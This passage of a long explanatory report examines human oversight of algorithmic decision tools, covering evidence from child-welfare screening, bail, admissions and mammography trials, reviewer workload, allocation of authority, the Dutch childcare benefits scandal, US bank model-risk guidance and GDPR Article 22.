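The gap was smaller when staff made the decisions than when the tool decided alone, at every threshold the researchers tried. In interviews and observation sessions with 13 caseworkers and supervisors, they found that staff considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

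But staff could have narrowed the gap without using good judgement. If they had reversed 30 per cent of the tool's decisions at random, they would have screened in about 58 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children, a gap of 8 points, and left many children in danger. The interviews are better evidence that staff had reasons for their decisions. A gap may also reflect real differences in need, and Cheng and Chouldechova attribute the racial gap at most scores to other features of the cases and to differences in which families the fault affected.

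Elsewhere, human discretion has widened a racial gap. A Kentucky reform linked a recommended bail decision to each defendant's risk score. Albright found in 2019 that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, a less encouraging result for human oversight. The second reviewer in the example above likewise followed good and bad recommendations at the same rate.

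One likely explanation is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a system recommends rejecting a woman with a middling application, the advice may look reasonable. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many recommendations and finds that the system favours men with similar applications. A hotline worker who sees a low score for a family with a long record has evidence of an error, but a recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time may have none. The professionals were therefore not necessarily careless, and telling them to pay more attention might not solve the problem.

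The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and people may take more care with a real applicant or a real child. But the experimenters controlled the advice, so the result, unlike the one from Allegheny, does not depend on which cases happened to get bad advice.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A review step like that gives the organisation human approval for each decision but does little to remove the worst errors.

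### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Neither study shows whether people make better decisions with a score than without one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based tool mentioned earlier. The tool uses nine factors about a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release him on a signature, without payment.

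In each of the 1,891 cases, it was random whether the judge saw the score and recommendation. The researchers counted two errors: releasing on a signature someone who then missed court or offended, and requiring bail from someone who would have done neither if released on a signature. The second error is hard to count because nobody knows how a defendant would have behaved under a different decision.

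Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 750 on a signature, of whom 600 behave. With the score, they release 740, of whom 595 behave. Let N be the number in each group who would behave if released on a signature. We don't know N, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. The number of people who had to post bail needlessly is N − 600 without the score and N − 595 with it, so the score led to five more such errors, whatever N is.

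In the real data, the score made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error or to the total. It did have some influence on judges, who agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5 per cent when they had. Most of the agreement in the second figure would have happened without the tool, so an organisation that recorded only that figure might overestimate how often its staff were following the tool.

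This trial is the source of the earlier finding that the tool alone made more errors than judges and recommended bail too often. The tool never decided cases on its own in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for each difference, but the ranges were narrow enough to be informative. In cases where judges had not seen the tool's advice, the tool recommended bail for 36 per cent of defendants, while judges required bail from 25 per cent.

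The researchers also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a large language model, and asked it to decide as a judge. Like the tool, it was harsher than the judges and made more errors overall. The tool and Llama 3 generally did not differ significantly from the judges in how many risky people they released. The researchers tried weighting crime prevention against avoiding unnecessary bail at ratios from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1, and the data did not clearly favour the tool at any of them, even when preventing crime mattered much more.

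Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the data as interim and the results as an illustration of their method, so the findings are provisional. The findings also cover only one county, a simple tool and a language model released in 2024 that was not trained for this task. The same judges handled cases with and without the score, so anything they learned from it could have influenced their decisions in the cases without it and made the two groups more alike.

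The result fits most of what researchers have seen in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing, and find no sign that judges rely on them too much. They cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the scores' influence declined over time. In a laboratory study, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The greater danger may be that courts pay for scores that change little, rather than that judges follow them blindly.

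### Two scores for the same applicant

Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, because each was trained on a slightly different set of past cases. If decision-makers follow whichever score they see, a person's prospects depend partly on an arbitrary technical choice.

Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were similarly accurate but placed 73 per cent of the 19,545 applications in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. No one could know in advance which model was better, so the researchers did not deliberately assign any applicant to the worse one.

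Among the 14,305 applications on which the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened, as would be expected if officers were relying heavily on the score.

The 95 per cent confidence interval still includes an increase of about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an increase of that size would raise their chances by about a quarter. The experiment rules out a large effect on most applicants, but not one that would matter to an applicant near the borderline.

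It also does not show why the score had so little effect. Officers may have given it little weight, or they may have used it but ignored small differences between scores. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this does not show that officers used it. The models had learned to predict the university's own decisions, so admission rates would have risen with the score to some extent even if nobody had looked at it.

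The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention, and did not use it as a cut-off. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. The same officers might have reacted differently to a screen that displayed "reject".

### Do people and systems do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

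| Comparison | Average effect of the combination |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people using AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain over people alone is the relevant result if the law requires a person to decide, but the loss against the better of the two matters more if the organisation could automate the decision.

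Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so people would have done better to accept every answer from the AI.

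Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mistaken a crow for a raven, but someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for deciding when the AI is wrong, so many of her corrections introduce errors.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and the averages hide large differences between experiments. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and their tasks may not resemble those in a hospital or benefits office. The combination also did worse when people had to choose between options (−0.27) than when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, though this could be due to chance). Most decisions in hospitals, courts and welfare offices are choices between options.

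### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff avoided following wrong scores, and found that they mostly did. Cheng and colleagues report that the same tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it had learned to predict, so a researcher who counted only those outcomes could conclude that staff at the same hotline made the results worse. But the staff had a different aim, since they had to consider a child's immediate safety while the tool predicted events over the next two years. An organisation has to define a good decision before it can judge whether its staff rely on a score too much or too little.

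Differences in the work probably explain the rest. Hotline staff had their own information, and the admissions officers had whole files to read. In many laboratory tasks, people see only the case the AI has already assessed, so they have less to check its answer against. The type of error also matters, because staff can catch a false zero by opening the record it contradicts, but nothing in one woman's application would reveal a bias against women.

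How an organisation presents the score may also affect how people use it, though none of these studies tested this directly. In Allegheny, closing a mandatory case took extra effort, and staff investigated more than half of the cases wrongly classed as mandatory. In the admissions office, the score came without a recommendation and had no detectable effect. Organisations control much of how a score is presented, so changing the presentation can be part of the remedy for over-reliance.

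Vaccaro and colleagues found that human involvement reduced accuracy in tasks where the AI was stronger. The experiments they combined ended in 2023, and AI systems have since become much more capable. If the pattern still holds, giving people the final say will reduce accuracy in more tasks. Forecasts about defendants or families may improve less with better models, since even a perfect analysis of the records would miss what nobody recorded.

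## Arranging the decision so that a person makes it

An organisation that has a person review a score before a decision still has to choose what the reviewer sees, in what order and for how long. If it chooses badly, the reviewer will only confirm the score. Such a review can do harm because people trust it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, finds strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks of AI.

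### Which cases get a score

Scoring every case can do harm even though a reviewer can ignore the number, because advice makes people less willing to say that they cannot tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7 per cent. A caseworker who would otherwise have asked for another document may decide at once if a score is on the screen.

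An organisation can withhold the score when it is least useful, for example when key records are missing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists the model's uncertainty, task difficulty and the expected value of the advice as possible grounds for withholding it. A drawback is that some of the withheld advice would have been right. The screen should make clear that a missing score is not a low score.

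### Passing cases to whoever is likelier to be right

A stricter way to divide the work is learning to defer, in which an algorithm decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. It passes on a case x when the person's expected error is no higher than its own:

defer if P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

Suppose an office handles 100 claims.

| | Claims | Model is right | Reviewer is right |
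|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 95% | 90% |
| Unusual | 40 | 65% | 80% |

The model alone would decide 83 claims correctly (57 routine and 26 unusual), and the reviewer alone 86 (54 routine and 32 unusual). Under the rule, the model decides the routine claims and the reviewer the unusual ones, and together they get 89 right (57 + 32). If some errors are worse than others, the office should compare the expected harm from errors instead of error rates.

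The rule depends on knowing how accurate the reviewer is. If she is tired and gets only 60 per cent of the unusual claims right, the total falls to 81, which is worse than the model alone. If the office believes she is right 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80, the model decides every claim and the total is 83. This second mistake is harder to detect, because she never sees the claims that would show her skill.

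Human skill changes during a day's work. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 83 per cent in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. They built a deferral system that accounts for the time and the expert's recent results, and compared it with a standard system on sorting photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. The standard system and its expert got 90 to 94 per cent right, and the new system added 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the real people's answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

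The new system raised the AUC on chest X-rays from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the expert's fatigue in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart. They have not tested the system with working clinicians. They warn that an employer could use the record of each expert's errors to monitor staff.

Deferral has another weakness, which better estimates of skill would not fix. Suppose a payment is correct exactly when the address on the claim matches where the claimant lives. The model has only the address on the claim, and the reviewer knows only where the claimant lives. If half of all payments are correct, and neither fact alone makes a correct payment more likely, the model and the reviewer are each right half the time, and so is any rule for choosing between them. Someone with both facts would always be right. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves the general point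 with a similar example, and proposes asking the expert for the missing fact instead of handing over the decision.

Deferral also leaves some cases with no human decision. An organisation that wants a person to decide every case can still use a score to set how much attention each case gets.

### Dividing the reading of mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial tested this arrangement in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which catches more cancers than one reader would but takes up scarce specialists' time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial divided the work.

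In the AI group, software gave almost every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The readers could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, which readers saw only after a first look without the marks. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. A computer assigned the women to groups at random, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

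The table combines results for cancers found at screening, from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), with the final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round.

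| | AI group | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the upper limit was just within the accepted increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which is correct as a count, but a difference of this size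 could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear how much the extra detection helped the women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Some of the extra cancers were in situ (68 against 45), a type that has not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never does.

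The division worked because the software sorted the mammograms well. In the interim safety analysis, the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 led to six cancer diagnoses, while the 2,875 with a score of 10 led to 208. The trial could therefore drop the second reading for about nine in ten mammograms. An office whose model separates cases less well would take more risk by dropping as many second checks. All the reading also took place at one centre, with one make of equipment and mostly experienced radiologists.

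The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it does not show whether letting readers see the score helped. Lång and colleagues showed the score because they expected readers to look harder at high-risk images and be less quick to recall women with low-risk ones. They also warn that readers could come to rely more on the software over time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Mammograms with high scores went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. In both studies, people decided whom to recall.

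### Judging before seeing the score

Of the choices about how to arrange the decision, researchers have most directly tested whether the reviewer should record her own judgement before she sees the score. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start. The other eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer, which they could then change. The table shows how often each group was right about the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

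| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. If these figures were exact, judging first would raise overall accuracy only with a system that was wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6 per cent of the time. The figures are far from exact, because there were only 19 participants, and an organisation may care more about some errors than others. Still, the calculation shows that judging first can lower overall accuracy when the system is good.

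Judging first took no extra time: both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But those who judged first found the AI less useful and changed their answer in only 5 per cent of the cases where it disagreed.

Other professionals have changed their minds far more readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then moved about halfway towards it. They moved further under time pressure. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, when clinicians disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis 79 per cent of the time. So judging first does not reliably stop people from following the system.

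Randomised trials have produced mixed results on whether people should make their own judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this benefit among trainee teachers. Half of the AI's recommendations in that experiment were misleading, and judging first should help most in that situation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of diagnosis, the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they consulted it first, 82 per cent when they consulted it after making their own judgment, and 75 per cent without it. The difference between the first two groups could be chance, but those who consulted the AI first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

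Working through a case first might also keep people in practice, although one trial found no sign of this. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults checked health claims, some seeing the evidence before the AI's answer and others after it. About eight days later, those who returned judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better, and possibly slightly worse. The two groups' tasks differed in more than the order, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of order alone.

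A better reason to ask for a provisional judgement is that it records what the reviewer thought without the score. In the ear-disease study's 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 correct ones to incorrect ones. Without the first answers, the researchers would have known only how often the final diagnoses were right. An organisation that does not want this step for every case can require it for a random tenth.

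Judging a case before seeing the model's output makes most sense when the reviewer has evidence the model lacks and the model's errors are frequent or serious. If the model is much better than the reviewer and she has the same evidence, judging first will mostly preserve her mistakes.

### Prompts that force reflection

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people who might otherwise accept an answer without thinking. Others make people ask for the advice, wait for it, or write down why it might be wrong. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such devices reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice. Fogliato and colleagues note that these devices also slowed decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were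 often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Later evidence is less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. None of the three forcing prompts tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, possibly because a prompt to think again gives reviewers nothing new to consider. The prompts were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people they are meant to help.

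Prompts also take time that the reviewer could spend on evidence. A 30-second prompt on each of 500 flags adds up to more than four hours. An organisation should keep prompts for the few decisions that are hardest to undo and ask for something specific, such as "Which document shows that the income is wrong?"

### Evidence and uncertainty on the screen

The reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the score. Staff at the Allegheny hotline had the call and the original records, without which they could hardly have made up for the tool's false zeros. An explanation of the score is a poor substitute for such evidence unless the reviewer can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For a benefit claim, this suggests showing the payslip next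 to the declared income rather than listing the features that raised the score. The screen should also show which records the model used and when it read them, so that the reviewer does not count the same fact twice.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends showing how confident the system is. The X-ray experiment suggests that a confidence figure has less effect if a warning symbol appears beside it. The software showed a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle at 60 per cent or more. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, 20 per cent reported a finding when the figure was between 55 and 59, and 48 per cent did when it was between 60 and 65. The confidence figures in the two ranges were almost the same, so most of this jump probably came from the triangle. Among radiologists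 who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, the rise was smaller, from 25 to 40 per cent.

A screen could instead show that 14 of every 100 patients with this score turn out to have the condition. When a case is just above the threshold, the reviewer can then see that most flags with that score are false alarms. The number has to come from the organisation's own recent cases. The researchers in the X-ray experiment had to warn participants that its percentages were not frequencies of this kind.

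### Defaults, overrides and reasons

Every arrangement has a default, which is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a flagged claimant's payments stop unless someone objects, the model makes the decision whenever the reviewer is busy. If the payments continue until someone finds an error, a person has to decide to stop them. The default should normally be the outcome that does less harm if it is wrong. For a sepsis alert, this may mean a nurse visits the patient unless a doctor cancels the visit.

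A strong default does not have to end independent judgement. Readers in MASAI were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this category, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. These readers were experienced and examined the images, whereas a clerk who saw only the score would have had no grounds for making an exception.

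Approval rules can push reviewers towards the score. If a reviewer can agree with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to disagree, as Allegheny required for closing mandatory cases, agreeing is easier whatever the evidence. The EDPS adds that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation proves right. A second signature may still stop a careless override, but it is better to require one for actions that could do serious harm than for disagreeing with the model. For example, a benefits office could require two people to approve stopping any payment, whether or not the model had flagged the claim.

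If reviewers must give written reasons only when they override the indicator, a hurried reviewer has another motive to agree with it. Requiring a short record for every decision avoids this. The record should contain facts that someone else could check.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgement before seeing the score | Payment looks correct |
| Score shown | 21 of 100 claims like this contain an error |
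| Evidence opened | Tenancy agreement, last three payslips |
| Decision | Reduce the payment |
| Deciding fact | The March payslip shows £200 more than the claimant declared |

"Agree with the system" is not a reason, because it would fit every case. "Professional judgement" has the same fault when a reviewer disagrees.

### Enough minutes for each flag

None of these arrangements works if reviewers have too little time to check each flag. Suppose the model raises 500 flags a day and five reviewers each have seven hours to check them. Together they have 2,100 minutes, or 4.2 minutes per flag. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can check 140 flags and leave 360 unchecked. Checking all 500 would take 125 hours, or 18 reviewers. These figures assume that reviewers spend all seven hours checking flags, without meetings, phone calls or breaks.

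An organisation that ignores this calculation still gets 500 decisions a day, but in many of them staff will simply approve the score. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for staff to defer to the system. He reports from his own research that direct answers from a system made people more reliant on it over time, and then less able to notice even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece, but the pathology study also found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice.

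Suppose 70 of the 500 flags are correct, and a full check always finds the truth. The organisation has several options:

- **Fewer flags.** It can raise the threshold until the model produces 140. If these include 40 of the correct ones, the reviewers find 40 and miss 30.
- **Sampling.** Reviewers who check 140 flags at random will find about 20 correct ones. This is fewer, but it shows how accurate the flags are across the whole range of scores. Checking the 120 highest scores and a random 20 of the rest gives most of both benefits.
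- **More staff.** Eighteen reviewers would find all 70. Whether the extra 30 are worth 13 more salaries depends on the harm that each missed case does.
- **A faster check.** If better presentation of the evidence cuts a check to 10 minutes, the same five people can handle 210 flags.

If an organisation leaves some flags unchecked, it must not act against the people flagged on the score alone. A benefits office can keep paying a claim that nobody has checked, but a hospital cannot leave a possible sepsis case until the next day, so it has to raise the threshold or find more staff.

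Managers can see from ordinary records when reviewers have started approving flags without checking them. Reviewers decide in much less time than they would need to read the documents, or do not open the documents at all. They give the same reason, word for word, in case after case. They override fewer flags towards the end of a shift or when a backlog grows, although the flags are no more accurate then. Their provisional judgements start to match the score almost perfectly, which may mean that they have found a way to see it before judging.

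Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 screening mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds, so a fast decision is not always careless. High agreement may mean that the model is usually right. A manager can find out which explanation applies by having a second person fully check some of the approved flags without seeing the score or the first decision. If reviewers rely heavily on the system, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat it as if it were operating autonomously.

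## Assigning authority and legal responsibility

Even with enough time and good evidence, a reviewer can help a claimant only if she has the authority to override the score. She cannot fix a bad model, because she sees one case at a time, so someone else needs the authority to change the threshold or switch the model off. An organisation should write down who holds each power before anyone uses the model.

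### Six powers over a model

The table shows how a benefits office might assign them.

| Power | Who could hold it | Who should not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the use of the model | A senior official, after reading a validator's report | The team that built or bought it |
| Set the threshold | A committee that answers for the harm from both false alarms and misses | The vendor |
| Decide the case | The caseworker | Anyone who has not seen the evidence |
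| Override the model | The same caseworker | Only a supervisor |
| Suspend the model | The validator, and a named manager on duty | Only the manager whose targets depend on it |
| Answer to the person affected | An appeals officer who can change the decision | The caseworker who made the decision |

The person who makes a decision should also have the authority to override the model's score. If a caseworker signs every decision but needs permission to disagree with the score, she is responsible for results she does not control.

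The other powers need more separation. People who have spent months building a model, and may have promised it to a director, are badly placed to judge whether it is good enough. If the model supplies most of a fraud unit's cases, a manager who must recover £50 million a year would miss his target by switching it off, even if most of its flags were wrong. A caseworker who hears a complaint about her own decision has to admit a mistake to correct it.

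It can make sense to let several people suspend a model but only one approve its return. If someone suspends a benefits model without good reason, the office goes back to its old procedure for a few days, which usually does less harm than leaving a faulty model running. But this reasoning assumes that staff can still work without the model, and suspending a sepsis alert can itself put patients at risk.

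A small clinic cannot afford a separate unit for each power. It could ask another clinic to validate the model and hear complaints, but its own staff would still need the authority to suspend the model.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials received no explanation for a high score, so they could not see whether nationality had contributed to it. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

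Officials also had little say over what happened when they found an error. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €300 could have to repay the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019. Many parents could not get an ordinary payment plan, because officials had classed them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

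People inside and outside the authority objected but could not stop what it was doing. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote a memo about a fraud investigation in which the authority had stopped payments to hundreds of parents. She concluded that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017 but could not order it. When some parents asked for their files, they received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

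A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed parliament and the courts. Tens of thousands of parents had been victims. The government resigned the following month.

The model was only one cause of the harm. The investigation in Palmen's memo began with suspicions about a childminding agency, and the parents lost their benefits because they used it, so a fairer model would not have protected them. A less severe repayment rule would have helped both these parents and those the model flagged. The parent in the example would still have faced a review because of her score, but might have had to repay only a few hundred euros.

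A human reviewer could examine a flagged application but could not see why it was flagged, reduce the penalty or suspend the model. Legal advisers could see that something was wrong but could only advise. The people who could change the rules did not do so until the harm had become a national scandal.

### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have the most developed system for giving someone the power to object to a model. They have long used models to decide who gets credit and how much risk to take, and a mistake can cost them a great deal of money. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, set the pattern in the United States. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

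Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. This depends on three things:

- **Incentives.** Validators should generally not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. A bank can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews.
- **Competence.** They need to understand both the modelling technique and the business that uses it.
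- **Influence.** They need explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to someone senior enough to act on them.

The regulators suggested judging validators' influence by results, such as past cases in which validation changed a model or its use. This test is useful elsewhere too. If a hospital's validators have reviewed 40 models and never changed one, either the developers are exceptionally good or the validators have no influence.

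Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was not supposed to use a model with significant deficiencies until it had resolved them, except under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was supposed to reject the model. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also required the bank to review each model at least once a year. The bank was also supposed to track overrides, because frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed more work.

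The regulators did not expect users alone to challenge models enough, because users tend to question results that hurt them more than results that help them. A lending manager, for example, may complain about a model that rejects too many of his customers but is less likely to complain about one that approves too many.

Events at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 show what can happen when validators lack influence. A trading unit that was exceeding its risk limits introduced a new model that roughly halved its reported risk. This removed a warning about the unit's trades, although the model did not cause them. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the unit had pressed the validators to finish quickly, and that they approved the model despite noticing problems with it. The calculations also contained a spreadsheet error that probably made the risk look smaller. The unit lost more than $6 billion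 that year.

### The 2026 bank guidance

US regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 and replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance still includes effective challenge, and the people who provide it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

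The revised guidance omits much of the earlier detail, including the annual review, the advice to reject a badly deficient model and the tracking of overrides. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it takes precautions, such as limiting what it uses the model for. The regulators now consider the rigour of a validation more important than the validators' position in the organisation, although they still warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

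The guidance also has less force. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance sets no enforceable standards, that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and that it is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Its president argued that the old guidance predated generative AI and had created uncertainty that made it harder for banks to innovate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

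Neither version provides evidence that banks with independent validators make better decisions, so the argument for independent validation relies mostly on reasoning and on failures such as JPMorgan's. A hospital or welfare office that wants to copy it should probably start from the withdrawn 2011 text, which is clearer about when validators should be able to stop a model.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that take actions on their own). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the guidance still covers models that are not generative, which would include an ordinary credit score. In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, which is mainly about generative AI and agents. This framework creates no new requirements either. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents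 In Banking* (2026) says examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a high-consequence system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight worked.

### Decisions based solely on a score in Europe

Outside banking, the law mostly regulates the decision about the individual. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies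 on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision.

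The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could have refused to explain its score and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

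The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. An organisation that records reviewers' provisional judgements can use them to estimate its reliance. If reviewers change their judgements to match the score nearly every time the two differ, the organisation should assume that the score is determining the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so organisations should check the current text. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

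### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

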